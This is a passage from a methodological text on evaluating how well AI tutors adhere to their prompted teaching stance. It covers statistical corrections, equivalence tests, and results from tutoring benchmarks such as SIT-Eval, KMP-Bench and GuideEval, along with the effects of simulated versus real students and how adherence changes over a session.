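Comparing each pair of three conditions on the eight categories of the pharmacist codebook takes 24 tests. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 71%. Overlap between the tests reduces this risk, but not by enough. When Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models, six uncorrected comparisons produced at least one false winner 19% of the time, compared with 26% for independent tests. A single overall test reduced the rate to 5%, and *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, reduced it to 4%.

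*Holm's method* is less strict than the Bonferroni correction but controls the chance of any false positive equally well. With 24 tests, the smallest *p*-value must be below 0.05/24, the next below 0.05/23 and so on, until one fails. The count must include every test the researchers ran, even those they don't report.

De Souza and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction for the three pairwise model comparisons within each criterion, but did not correct for the number of criteria. They ran 25 overall tests, of which 20 were significant. With a threshold of 0.05/25 = 0.002, four of these would no longer be significant, including the one on the average grade for explanations and analogies, but the differences in immediate solutions would still be significant by a wide margin.

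### Showing that two prompts do the same

Sometimes the aim is to show that nothing has changed, for example when a developer shortens a prompt or moves it to a new model. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes a procedure for this. The researcher decides in advance on the smallest difference that would matter, say 10 percentage points of problematizing, then uses two one-sided tests to check whether the data rule out a difference of +10 or more and of −10 or less. To pass both tests, the 90% confidence interval has to lie entirely between those bounds. A non-significant difference isn't enough to show that nothing has changed, because a study with four sessions would rarely find anything significant.

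Suppose the shorter prompt produces 3 points more problematizing. With a standard error of 3 points, the interval runs from −2 to 8, and the prompts are equivalent for the developer's purposes. With a standard error of 6, it runs from −7 to 13, and the result is inconclusive. An ordinary significance test would find no significant difference in either case. A very large study could find a statistically significant difference that is too small to matter.

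In the Socratic condition of the chatbot comparison, ChatGPT provided an immediate solution in none of 150 evaluations and Gemini in two, and the difference was not significant. If the evaluations were independent, the 90% interval for the difference would run from about −1 to 4 percentage points, narrow enough to call the models equivalent within 5 points. But each judge contributed 25 of the evaluations for each model, so they may not be independent. An intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.1 within judges would widen the interval to about −5 to 8 points, too wide to support equivalence within 5 points.

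Showing that two conditions are equivalent takes a lot of data. Lakens calculates that an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within half a standard deviation requires about 70 independent observations (in a prompt comparison, sessions) per group, and that narrowing the margin to a fifth of a standard deviation raises this to 429. The pharmacist study, with 63 apprentices, had a good chance of showing equivalent learning only if the margin was at least about three quarters of a standard deviation.

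### Distance from a target profile

None of these tests measures adherence, because they compare agents with each other. If the designer is willing to write down the intended shares, a simple distance can compare each agent with its own target:

distance = ½ Σ |*p* − *q*|

Here *p* is the observed share of a category, *q* is the target share, and the sum runs over all categories. The result is the fraction of utterances that would have to change category for the agent to match the target exactly. It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 if no category appears in both profiles.

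| | Structuring | Problematizing | Other | Distance from own target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, target | 70% | 20% | 10% | |
| Agent A, observed | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.10 |
| Agent B, target | 20% | 70% | 10% | |
| Agent B, observed | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.25 |

The observed profiles are 0.15 apart. With 30 sessions of 30 utterances per agent and a design effect of 3.9, a test comparing their structuring shares would give *p* ≈ 0.001, so the difference is well established. However, the targets are 0.50 apart, and B, which was supposed to problematize most of the time, structures as often as it problematizes.

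An agent with no assigned stance would provide a baseline for both scores. Suppose its shares are 55%, 35% and 10%, which puts it 0.15 from A's target and 0.35 from B's. A's prompt has then closed a third of the distance to its target, and B's has closed 29%. The two prompts are therefore about equally effective, and A scores better mainly because its target was closer to the model's default behavior.

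Chance inflates the distance in short sessions. An agent whose true shares are 70%, 20% and 10% will be about 0.14 from its target on average in sessions of ten utterances, which is worse than A's score. It is better to average the profiles of many sessions before calculating the distance to the target, and to resample whole sessions to estimate the uncertainty. But averaging can hide failures. If half of the sessions are 90% structuring and 10% other, and the rest are 50% structuring, 40% problematizing and 10% other, the average profile matches A's target exactly even though every session is 0.20 away from it.

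The distance also treats all categories alike. If B's problematizing share were 10 points too low, its distance would be 0.10 whether those points went to extra structuring or to telling students the answer.

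## Checking the stance rule by rule

Conditional rules can show whether a tutor makes the right move at the right moment, if each situation comes up often enough. *SIT-Eval* (Mussabayev, Zavertyaev and colleagues, 2026) uses twelve such rules to test Socratic maths tutors and compare a short prompt with a detailed one.

### From situations to verdicts

Under one rule, if the student says "I don't understand", the tutor must ask what exactly is unclear instead of guessing. Under two other rules, if the student gives the correct final answer, the tutor must accept it without demanding the steps and then summarize the solution.

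A language model plays the student. For each turn, a program picks with equal probability from nine actions, including an ambiguous reply, a change of subject, an outburst of worry, a wrong step and a complete solution. The student has to carry out the chosen action even if the tutor has just asked about something else. The sequence of actions is fixed for each maths problem, so every tutor faces the same sequence on that problem.

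Equal probabilities produce enough examples of rare situations. If real students changed the subject in 2% of their turns, 650 recorded turns would contain about 13 examples, compared with about 72 when nine actions are equally likely. But the overall score then no longer estimates how often a tutor would break its rules with real students. A developer with real logs could correct for this by weighting each action's score by how common that action is.

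An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, first decides whether the student carried out the action. If so, it applies only the rules that the action triggers, and passes or fails the tutor on each.

In one published dialogue, Gerald and Julia share 100 dollars in the ratio 3:2, Gerald spends 10 dollars on a book, and the student has to work out how much he has left. The tutor is Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the detailed prompt. When the student asks about the weather, the tutor jokes and returns to the problem, which is a pass. When the student says "I don't understand", the tutor guesses what the trouble is and asks two questions at once, which breaks two rules. At the end, the student gives the correct answer, 50 dollars, but the tutor asks to see the first step, which breaks both rules about ending a problem.

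The tutor passed 25 of 29 checks, or 86%. The score drops to 72% if each of the eleven rules that came up gets equal weight, because the tutor failed three of them the only time each applied. The overall scores in SIT-Eval also weight rules equally, so the single turn that ends a problem determines the scores on two of the twelve rules.

### How far to trust the judge

To validate the judge, Mussabayev and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 500 dialogues. The tutor had instructions to follow a particular rule in half of the replies and to break it in the other half. Three human experts checked 100 of the dialogues and found problems with fewer than 1% of the items.

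The judge's verdict matched the intended one in 2,655 of 3,145 cases, or 84.4%. It wrongly failed good replies 2.36 times as often as it wrongly passed bad ones. With equal numbers of good and bad replies, it failed about 22% of the good ones and passed about 9% of the bad ones. Even a flawless tutor would lose points, so a score of 0.82 doesn't mean that a tutor broke its rules 18% of the time.

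The judge was almost perfect on responding to emotions (100%) and handling distractions (99%). It was weakest on explaining and adapting (72%), not revealing new information (77%) and revealing information in portions (79%). These three rules matter most for answer leakage, and the judge scored below the 80% that Mussabayev and colleagues advise exceeding on every rule.

Two tutor replies to the Gerald and Julia problem show how little can separate a violation from an acceptable reply. In a validation dialogue, the tutor had instructions to reveal too much. When the student proposed adding 3 and 2, the tutor gave the sum, said that the money is divided into 5 equal parts and asked what each part is worth. In the test dialogue, the student found the 5, and the tutor then made the same remark about equal parts and asked the same question. The judge passed this reply. Supplying the sum may have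 been the only intended violation, but the tutor tells the student to divide in both replies. *The Assistance Dilemma* counts a question that performs the key step as giving that step away, so both replies would probably fail under its rule.

Violations may also have been easier to spot in the validation than in the real test, because Claude committed them on purpose and tutors commit them by accident.

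### A short prompt and a detailed one

The main test used 100 grade-school word problems from the public GSM8K collection. The short prompt already sets a Socratic stance, calling for a friendly, supportive tutor who asks one guiding question per turn, steers the student back to the task, checks the student's work and doesn't reveal solution steps. The detailed prompt lists all twelve rules. The table shows the share of checks that two of the models passed.

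| Rule | Claude Sonnet 4.5, short | Claude Sonnet 4.5, detailed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, short | Gemini 2.5 Pro, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't reveal new information | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Ask one leading question | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Reveal information in portions | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Clarify ambiguous replies | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Explain and adapt | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
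| Don't get distracted | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Respond to emotions | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Encourage | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Recognize a wrong step | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Recognize a correct step | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Accept a correct final answer | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Summarize the solution | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| **Overall** | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.73 |

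Two smaller downloadable models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B, improved by 6 and 5 points. GPT-5 got worse, falling from 0.75 to 0.62 in the paper's table, or to 52% in its text. Under the detailed prompt, 265 of GPT-5's 650 replies were empty, compared with 17 under the short prompt. Mussabayev and colleagues call this a technical issue. The likely cause is the limit of 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words) per output, which GPT-5 may have used up on hidden reasoning before writing anything to the student. The fall is therefore weak evidence about how well GPT-5 follows detailed teaching instructions.

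It's also unclear how the empty replies were scored. GPT-5 passed 74% of the checks on asking one leading question, which would be hard if two in five replies were blank and every blank counted as a failure. The text and the table might disagree because they treat blanks differently, but this is a guess.

Mussabayev and colleagues ran the detailed prompt five times with the two best models. Claude's overall score averaged 0.82 and Gemini's 0.71, each with a standard deviation of 0.01, so Claude's gain of 9 points is far larger than the variation between runs. Clarification scores varied much more, at 0.38 ± 0.10 for Claude and 0.18 ± 0.07 for Gemini. Both clarification scores in the table above happen to be above these averages. Claude clearly improved on clarification, but Gemini's rise from 0.09 might be mostly chance, especially since the short prompt was run only once.

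Claude was also judging its own replies, which could have inflated its lead over Gemini. When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the same dialogues, Claude still came first, by 84.3% to 79.0%. Mussabayev and colleagues write that this preserved the original gap of 5 points, but the original gap in their table is 9 points, so the size of Claude's lead seems to depend on the judge.

### What an average hides

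Claude with the short prompt and Gemini with the detailed prompt both scored 0.73 overall, but they would need different fixes. Claude revealed new information in about four checks out of ten, and Gemini in fewer than two. But at the end of the problem, Gemini refused to accept a correct answer two times out of three. A developer would prefer Gemini if the main concern is leakage, and Claude if it is annoying students who have already finished.

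The ending also accounts for much of the difference between the two models under the detailed prompt. Without the two rules about the ending, Claude's lead shrinks from 9 points to less than 4.

The largest gap is between emotional support and clarification. Across all 14 combinations of model and prompt, tutors passed 85% of the checks on support and encouragement, but only 12% of those on clarifying ambiguous replies. Mussabayev and colleagues suggest that training data contains plenty of encouragement but few requests for clarification. The results for SocraticLM fit this explanation. It was trained on Socratic dialogues that lack such requests, and it scored 0.90 on support and 0.02 on clarification. In an overall score, high marks for encouragement can offset low marks for guessing what a student means instead of asking.

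Scoring each rule separately also helps readers who disagree with part of the test. When a student answers "50 dollars", a problematizing tutor should probably ask how they got there, particularly if the student was stuck a moment ago. SIT-Eval counts that question as a failure. Someone who wants this kind of tutor can ignore or reverse the rule about accepting final answers and still use the other scores.

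### When the prompt contains the test

The detailed prompt contains the same twelve rules that the judge applies, so its score measures adherence fairly directly. The short prompt's score does not, because a tutor can follow that prompt without ever asking for clarification. Part of the improvement therefore comes from telling the model what the test rewards. Asking for clarification alone accounts for about 40% of Claude's overall gain.

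The improvement is still useful. A developer who wants a tutor to ask for clarification should say so in the prompt. Spelling out a rule also seems to help when the short prompt already covers it in general terms. Claude improved, for example, on returning to the task (0.76 to 0.94) and not revealing information (0.59 to 0.74). But the result doesn't show that detailed prompts make models better tutors in ways the rules don't mention. To test that, researchers could leave four of the rules out of the prompt and see whether the scores on those four still rise, or score both sets of dialogues with a separate codebook.

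*MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper, supplied the material for SIT-Eval's short prompt. It compared a simple request for an experienced, useful and caring maths teacher with a longer prompt that listed desired behaviours, such as nudging students and asking guiding questions. A small model trained to recognize good scaffolding compared each reply with a human teacher's. GPT-4o won 82% of these comparisons with the longer prompt, up from 50% with the simple one. Llama 3.1 70B rose from 63% to 70%, and SocraticLM stayed at 39%. In longer dialogues, the longer prompt still raised GPT-4o's win rate by 24 points but did not raise Llama's.

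*Sherpa* (2026) used the same benchmark to test a model before and after training it to tutor. With the simple prompt, the model won 33.1% of comparisons before training and 72.0% after. With the longer prompt, it won 74.0% before training and 90.3% after. The longer prompt alone therefore helped about as much as training alone.

Models can get worse at following each rule as the list of rules grows. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked models for short essays that obeyed lists of mechanical rules, such as word counts and forbidden words. Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed every rule in 93.8% of essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20, 23.8% with 40 and none with 80. More rules mean more chances to break one, but if each rule had stayed as easy to follow as it was in the lists of 10, Claude would still have obeyed every rule in about 77% of essays with 40 rules.

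Twelve teaching rules are near the safe end of that range, and a single student turn triggers only a few of them. But teaching rules take more judgement than word counts, and small models may struggle sooner. *MathBuddy* (2025), a study of a maths tutor that responds to students' emotions, found that smaller models sometimes gave variable results, especially with complex prompts. In SIT-Eval, the detailed prompt improved Qwen 2.5 7B overall, but its score for Socratic questioning fell slightly, from 0.58 to 0.54.

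### A different principle for each reply

SIT-Eval keeps the instructions fixed and varies what the student does. *From Solver to Tutor* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) introduces KMP-Bench, which covers maths from kindergarten to eighth grade and varies the instructions as well. Each item is a prewritten tutoring dialogue that stops just before a tutor's reply. The system prompt describes the tutor's persona, the student and the learning goal, and names one or two of six principles that the reply should follow: challenge, explanation, modelling (demonstrating a method), practice, questioning and feedback.

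An AI judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, compares the reply with a reference reply from the original dialogue. It records a win, tie or loss on four general criteria and on three more criteria for each named principle. One of the general criteria is adherence to the persona and teaching style, but Shi and colleagues report the four general criteria only as an average.

LearnLM 2.0 Flash, Google's model for education, and Qwen 2.5 72B, a general-purpose model, also had similar overall win rates (58.6% and 58.3%) but opposite strengths and weaknesses.

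| Principle named in the prompt | LearnLM 2.0 Flash | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge | 77.3% | 50.5% |
| Questioning | 73.5% | 54.0% |
| Explanation | 42.7% | 77.3% |
| Modelling | 24.9% | 71.5% |

LearnLM did well at making the student work but badly at demonstrating. A purely Socratic test would not have revealed this weakness, because none of its tasks require a demonstration.

Shi and colleagues also sorted 676 replies that lost to the reference, all from another model, DeepSeek-V3. Only 4.8% lost because of factual errors. The largest group, 32.5%, gave too much or too little help. In almost half of the losses, the tutor avoided the action it was told to perform, either by substituting another one (25.8%) or by asking a vague question (23.4%). In one example, the tutor had to demonstrate how to solve *x*/6 + 7 = 19. Instead, it mentioned subtracting 7 and asked whether the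 student would like to try, which would have been roughly right under a Socratic prompt.

The judge agreed with human annotators on 89.8% of judgements in a sample of 300 replies. That wasn't enough to rank the best models reliably. On this sample, the judge put DeepSeek-V3 about 1 point ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the humans put Claude slightly ahead. The annotators were doctoral students in computer science, who could check the maths but weren't necessarily experts on teaching.

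KMP-Bench is the better test of whether a model can change its way of teaching on request. It is weaker evidence that a model follows any one instruction, because a reply that follows the prompt can still lose to a better reference, and a reply that ignores it can beat a poor one. The tutor also writes only one reply, after a conversation in which someone else did the teaching. In SIT-Eval, the tutor has to continue from its own earlier replies, including its mistakes, and each verdict refers to a stated rule.

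Both benchmarks are limited to school mathematics, where the judge can usually tell a right step from a wrong one. A judge would have less basis for assessing a pharmacist discussing four possible causes. Mussabayev and colleagues acknowledge that their student's abrupt changes of behaviour fragment the conversations, and that their rules reflect a Western idea of Socratic teaching. The leading models in SIT-Eval date from 2025 and most of those in KMP-Bench are older, so the scores don't show how well the best tutor available now would perform.

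The method is easier to reuse than the scores. Mussabayev and colleagues recommend writing rules that a judge can check from the dialogue alone and, for each rule, at least two or three student lines that make breaking it the easiest response. If the role is a pharmacist who must not name a cause before the apprentice does, the apprentice might say, "I have no idea. What would you say it is?"

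## Who plays the student in the test

If the apprentice never asks for the cause, the pharmacist has few chances to break the rule against naming it. An adherence score therefore depends on both the tutor and whoever plays the student.

In the invented example below, a tutor has to ask guiding questions and withhold the answer. The tutor behaves identically in two tests, but the students behave differently.

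| What the student has just done | Tutor's adherence | Share of turns, cooperative students | Share of turns, impatient students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted a step | 95% | 80% | 40% |
| Said they were stuck | 80% | 15% | 20% |
| Asked for the answer | 40% | 5% | 40% |
| **Tutor's overall adherence** | | **90%** | **70%** |

A second tutor that kept to its prompt in 75% of turns, whatever the student did, would score 15 points below the first tutor with the cooperative students and 5 points above it with the impatient ones.

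The remedy is to calculate adherence separately for each situation and then weight all tutors' results by the same mix of situations:

reweighted score = Σ (share of the situation in the common mix × adherence in that situation)

Suppose real students attempt a step in 60% of turns, say they are stuck in 25% and ask for the answer in 15%. The first tutor then scores 83%, whichever test its adherence figures come from, and the second scores 75%.

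Reweighting can't help with situations that never come up in a test, and it leaves estimates imprecise for those that rarely do. If each test has 200 turns, the cooperative students ask for the answer only 10 times. Even if those turns are independent, the tutor's true adherence after such requests could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 69%. The impatient students ask 80 times, which narrows the range to 30–51%.

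The method also assumes that a tutor treats a situation the same way whenever it occurs. If a tutor refuses a student's first request for the answer but gives in to the third, the study needs separate categories for first and repeated requests. The tutor also partly causes the mix of situations, because confusing questions lead more students to ask for the answer. Reweighting removes that effect, so a study should also report the original score and the mix.

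A good test therefore needs enough examples of each situation and a realistic estimate of how often each one occurs. No single source of student turns provides both well.

### One conversation, two student replies

A fixed transcript, as in KMP-Bench, gives the most control over what the student says. Every tutor replies to the same student turn, so no tutor can score higher because it got an easier student.

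In *Discerning Minds or Generic Tutors?*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used fixed transcripts to test whether tutors adapt. They took 800 real conversations between learners and a Socratic tutoring model, mostly about middle-school science, and labelled each student turn as a right answer, a wrong answer, understanding or confusion. They then wrote opposite versions of many turns while leaving the earlier conversation unchanged. The resulting benchmark, GuideEval, has 5,177 items, spread fairly evenly over the four labels.

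An AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored the replies. A tutor got 1 point for explicitly saying whether an answer was right or wrong, half a point for only implying it, and 0 for misjudging the answer. The judge also checked whether the tutor moved on after a right answer and explained things differently after the student answered wrongly or expressed confusion. The table shows average scores out of 1.

| Model | Recognizes a right answer | Recognizes a wrong answer | Moves on after a right answer | Adapts after a wrong answer | Adapts to stated confusion |
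|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| SocraticLM | 0.91 | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.49 |

With a student who is always right, Claude would look like an excellent tutor. SocraticLM, which was trained for Socratic teaching, recognized right answers almost as well as Claude but hardly ever adapted after a wrong one. Most of the models also adapted better when a student admitted confusion than when the model had to infer the problem from a wrong answer.

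The benchmark can expose a tutor that treats every student alike because its items come in pairs. A tutor that always said "Exactly, now try the next part" would score perfectly on right answers and fail on wrong ones, and its mediocre average would understate the problem. Liu, Li and colleagues therefore also counted the pairs in which a tutor moved on with one student and adapted its explanation for the other. Qwen3-32B did this in 76% of the pairs of right and wrong answers, and GPT-4.1 in 54%.

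The scoring doesn't suit every stance. A problematizing tutor might respond to a wrong answer with a question that exposes the contradiction, and would get only half a point for recognizing it as wrong. Some low scores in that column may therefore reflect a Socratic style rather than a failure to notice the mistake.

A tutor that writes only one reply also never has to deal with a student who ignores its question. If the earlier turns are good Socratic teaching, they may make the test easier by giving the model something to imitate.

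### Simulated students who cooperate

A language model that plays the student can respond to whatever the tutor says, for as many turns as the test requires. *EducationQ* (Shi, Liang and Xu, 2025) used one to compare 14 models as teachers. The student, Llama 3.1 70B, first answered 1,498 difficult multiple-choice questions. It then discussed each question with the teacher for five rounds and answered again. The teacher could see whether the first answer was right, but not the answer options.

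The outcome was the improvement in the student's test score, which doesn't measure adherence but depends on the student in the same way. Shi, Liang and Xu also tried other student models on a subset of 198 questions. The table shows the improvement in percentage points.

| Student | Taught by Llama 3.1 70B | Taught by Qwen 2.5 72B | Taught by Mistral Nemo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.6 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
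| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8.6 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Mistral Nemo | 7.1 | 2.5 | 0.0 |

The three teachers finish in the same order with every student, which Shi, Liang and Xu take as evidence that the choice of student hardly affects the ranking. But the size of the improvement does depend on the student. When Mistral Nemo was the teacher, the Llama student had a net gain of nine questions, while a student played by another copy of Mistral Nemo had no net gain.

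The kind of student also stayed the same when the model changed. The prompt told the student to analyse the problem and express its thoughts and uncertainties, and its turns averaged 260 tokens, while the teacher's averaged 74. Human experts reviewed some of the dialogues and found no teacher that had given the answer away. That is weak evidence that these teachers would withhold answers from real students, because the teachers couldn't see the options and the student wasn't told to demand the answer. Shi, Liang and Xu acknowledge that their student doesn't represent the range of ages, backgrounds and motivations among real students.

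Real students write much less. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined online chats in which human tutors helped middle-school students with maths. The students averaged about four words per turn. The researchers gave various models the conversation up to a certain point, had them write the student's next turn and compared it with the student's real reply. Models that were only prompted to act like a student gave too many right answers, asked for information too often, and produced too few simple acknowledgements and off-topic remarks.

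Simulated students were especially bad at reproducing real students' mistakes. When the real student had made an error, GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt made the same one about 2% of the time. With a summary of how the student behaved in that same conversation, it did so 19% of the time. Training smaller models on real chats made their turns much closer to real students' in length and style, but they still reproduced only 5–8% of the errors. If a tutor's prompt has rules about responding to mistakes, a prompted student will trigger them too rarely, and often with mistakes that real students wouldn't make.

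A customer service study gives an estimate of how much a cooperative simulator can inflate scores. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play customers with the same AI agent and the same 165 tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers were more polite, gave more information at once and complained less. Tutoring may well differ, but a student who volunteers their reasoning is also easier to teach.

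Telling a simulator to act more like a person doesn't necessarily help. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's prompt using their findings, some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

### Simulated students who are difficult on purpose

A test can also assign the student difficult behaviour. SIT-Eval does this by picking one of its nine actions at random each turn, with equal probability. Some real students try to get the tutor to give them answers, so tests of tutors meant for real use should include such attempts.

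Giving the learner one character for the whole conversation may be more natural for a clinical role. *DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as educators who explain to hospital patients what to do after going home. The 320 cases came from anonymized hospital records. Llama 3.3 70B played each patient as neutral, anxious, distrustful, highly conscientious or inclined to understate symptoms. The patients also varied in education, health literacy and memory of their medical history.

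A simulated patient can slip out of character, for instance by becoming calm and cooperative when it is supposed to be distrustful. If that happened more often with some educators than with others, the comparison would be unfair. Jang and colleagues therefore used another model, Qwen3.5-9B, to monitor the conversation. After a small lapse, this model added a correction to the patient's instructions for its next turn. After a severe one, it discarded the turn and had the patient generate a new one, and after repeated failures it stopped the session.

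The overseer also assessed each of the educator's turns, but only logged the verdict. It never corrected, repeated or blocked a turn, because doing so would have changed the behaviour the test was supposed to measure.

The patient's personality made a large difference. After each conversation, the patient answered questions about its diagnosis, treatment and next steps, without access to the medical details in its original instructions. After talking to GPT-5.5, neutral patients scored 0.80 out of 1 on comprehension, and distrustful ones scored 0.53. Patients who talked to the much smaller Qwen3-4B scored between 0.51 and 0.59, whatever their personality. A test with only neutral patients would therefore have shown GPT-5.5 ahead by at least 0.21, and a test with only distrustful ones by about 0.02.

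Some of this drop may come from how Llama plays distrust, because the patient kept its personality while answering the questions. A checklist of the topics covered in the conversation comes closer to measuring adherence, since the educator's prompt lists the topics it has to cover. GPT-5.5's scores on this checklist ranged only from 0.64 with distrustful patients to 0.73 with those who played down their symptoms. The patient's personality therefore affected the educator's behaviour too, but less than it affected the patient's comprehension.

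Two emergency physicians talked to 48 of the simulated patients. On each criterion, such as personality and health literacy, they agreed at least 91% of the time that the patients fitted their descriptions. But this doesn't show how real anxious patients would react to an AI educator, and Jang and colleagues haven't yet compared their results with real encounters. The overseer could also make patients too orderly, because its list of faults includes repetition and drifting off the subject, while the anxious patient's instructions are to repeat questions and jump between worries. The overseer receives those instructions too, which should prevent some unnecessary corrections.

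### What real learners do

Only real learners can show how often each situation occurs. Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, compared benchmark conversations with chats from tutors in actual use. They report analysing 9,490 chats from nine datasets, but the datasets in their table total 9,098.

An AI judge, GPT-5-mini, gave each turn two scores, taking the preceding conversation into account. Chatbot scaffolding runs from 1 (giving the answer directly) to 5 (a minimal, well-aimed question that leaves the thinking to the student). The study also applies this score to human tutors. Student uptake runs from +1, when the student does what the tutor asked, to −1, when the student rejects the tutor's approach or changes direction. The table shows averages across chats.

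| Dataset | Tutor | Student | Scaffolding | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathDial | Human | Simulated | 3.70 | 0.75 |
| MathTutorBench | Human | Mixed | 3.97 | 0.80 |
| QATD2k | Human | Real | 3.02 | 0.76 |
| PATS | AI | Simulated | 3.60 | 0.59 |
| CoMTA | AI, told to scaffold | Real | 4.05 | 0.68 |
| RECIPE4U | AI, told to scaffold | Real | 2.43 | 0.36 |
| StemChat | AI, told to scaffold | Real | 2.86 | 0.30 |
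| StudyChat | AI, not told to scaffold | Real | 1.67 | −0.02 |
| MathsChat | AI, not told to scaffold | Real | 1.41 | −0.07 |

The first four datasets are benchmarks, and the other five come from real use. Uptake is clearly lower in real use, except in CoMTA, which consists of chats selected as examples of effective tutoring.

Simulated students can't be the whole explanation, because the real students in QATD2k followed their human tutors about as readily as the simulated ones in MathDial did. The tutor also opens and leads the conversation in the benchmarks, whereas students in the deployments start the chat, decide what to ask and leave when they like. Neagu and colleagues suggest that students feel less accountable to a chatbot, since they can ignore its questions without seeming rude or incapable.

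In one chat, StemChat, a tutor for university students of science and engineering, scaffolded consistently until the student explicitly demanded the answer, and then revealed it. A student who kept answering the tutor's questions might never have exposed this weakness.

As in this example, students who demand answers can reduce how much a tutor scaffolds. Among the tutors told to scaffold, chats with more scaffolding had somewhat higher uptake, with a rank correlation of 0.35. Neagu and colleagues conclude that more scaffolding encourages uptake only weakly and inconsistently, but the correlation can't separate the effect of scaffolding on uptake from the effect of students on scaffolding.

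The scores are approximate. Two human raters agreed with the judge's uptake scores in 79% of 282 chats, but in only 57% of the chats that averaged around +0.5, so small differences between the benchmarks mean little. The scaffolding score also penalizes a tutor for repeating a correct answer the student has already found, which happens regularly in real use because students often keep asking questions after solving the problem.

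Uptake measures whether a student follows along with the tutor, which is different from how much effort the student makes. A student who answers the tutor's question with "I don't know" gets +1 for following along. In one CoMTA chat, the tutor asked for the quadratic formula and the student got −0.5 for asking whether another method would work. In MathsChat, a student who received a full solution and replied with their own working, possibly to check it, got −1.

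Neagu and colleagues therefore argue that bypassing scaffolding is not necessarily harmful. The student may be outsourcing the work, or may know what help they need. Someone who has been stuck for hours may benefit more from a direct answer than from another question. The chat alone often doesn't show which is true, so Neagu and colleagues want future tests to include the student's goals and earlier attempts.

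The reason a tutor gives an answer affects adherence only if the prompt makes an exception for it. If the prompt forbids giving answers without exception, a tutor that gives one breaks the rule even when doing so helps the student. If a developer wants an exception for students who have already made several serious attempts, the prompt should say so, and the test should include students who qualify and students who don't.

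Researchers have little control over real learners. They can't replay a conversation to see how the same student would have responded to another tutor, and students may choose different tutors for different purposes. Random assignment, as in the pharmacist study, makes the groups comparable on average, but important situations may still come up too rarely to measure.

### Combining the sources

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking and main conclusions hold. A tutor's developer could similarly measure adherence in each situation with scripted students, weight the results using logs of real chats, and test the reweighted score against a small number of coded sessions with new students. If the reweighted score is 83% but the tutor keeps to its prompt in only 65% of turns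 in a reasonably large set of real sessions, the real students are probably doing something that the scripts or categories don't cover.

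## How the stance changes over a long session

An adherence score for each situation still averages over the whole session, so it can't show whether a tutor that withholds the answer in turn 2 would also withhold it in turn 18 if the student asked in the same words. To find out, researchers have to track adherence over time. Even then, several things other than drift can make a tutor seem to get worse.

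### Adherence by turn

The simplest chart plots the share of sessions in which the tutor keeps its stance at each turn. This curve can fall even if the tutor never changes, because some students stay longer than others. Suppose 60 of 100 students are confident and finish after ten turns, while the other 40 struggle and stay for twenty. If the tutor keeps its stance in 90% of turns with confident students and 70% with struggling ones throughout, the curve drops from 82% to 70% after turn ten.

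| Turns | Sessions still running | Confident students | Struggling students | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 100 | 90% | 70% | 82% |
| 11–20 | 40 | None left | 70% | 70% |

The average falls by 12 points, although no session got worse. The tutor can also seem to improve if students leave as soon as they get the answer, because the average no longer includes the sessions in which the tutor gave in.

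Comparing early and late turns of the same sessions avoids this problem. In the 40 long sessions above, adherence is 70% in both halves. A mixed model can make the same comparison using all the sessions:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × *t* + *u*

Here *p* is the probability that the tutor keeps its stance in a given turn, *t* is the number of tutor turns before it, and *u* is the session's own tendency toward keeping the stance. If *a* is 2.2 and *b* is −0.05, adherence in a typical session falls from 90% in the first turn to 78% in the twentieth. Because *u* accounts for most of the difference between easy and hard sessions, *b* mainly reflects change within them. If hard sessions also last longer, *b* still partly reflects differences between sessions, so it helps to add each session's length to the equation.

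The equation assumes gradual change. If a pharmacist kept its rules for seventeen turns and broke them in the last three, the equation would show a slow decline, so researchers should also plot the raw data.

The student's behaviour also changes during a session, and a student who starts by attempting steps may end by demanding the answer. If the tutor handles attempts well and demands badly, adherence will fall, but the tutor might have given in just as easily to a demand in turn 1. Adding the student's latest action to the equation separates the effect of demands from that of session length, provided that some demands come early and some attempts come late.

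### Time to the first violation

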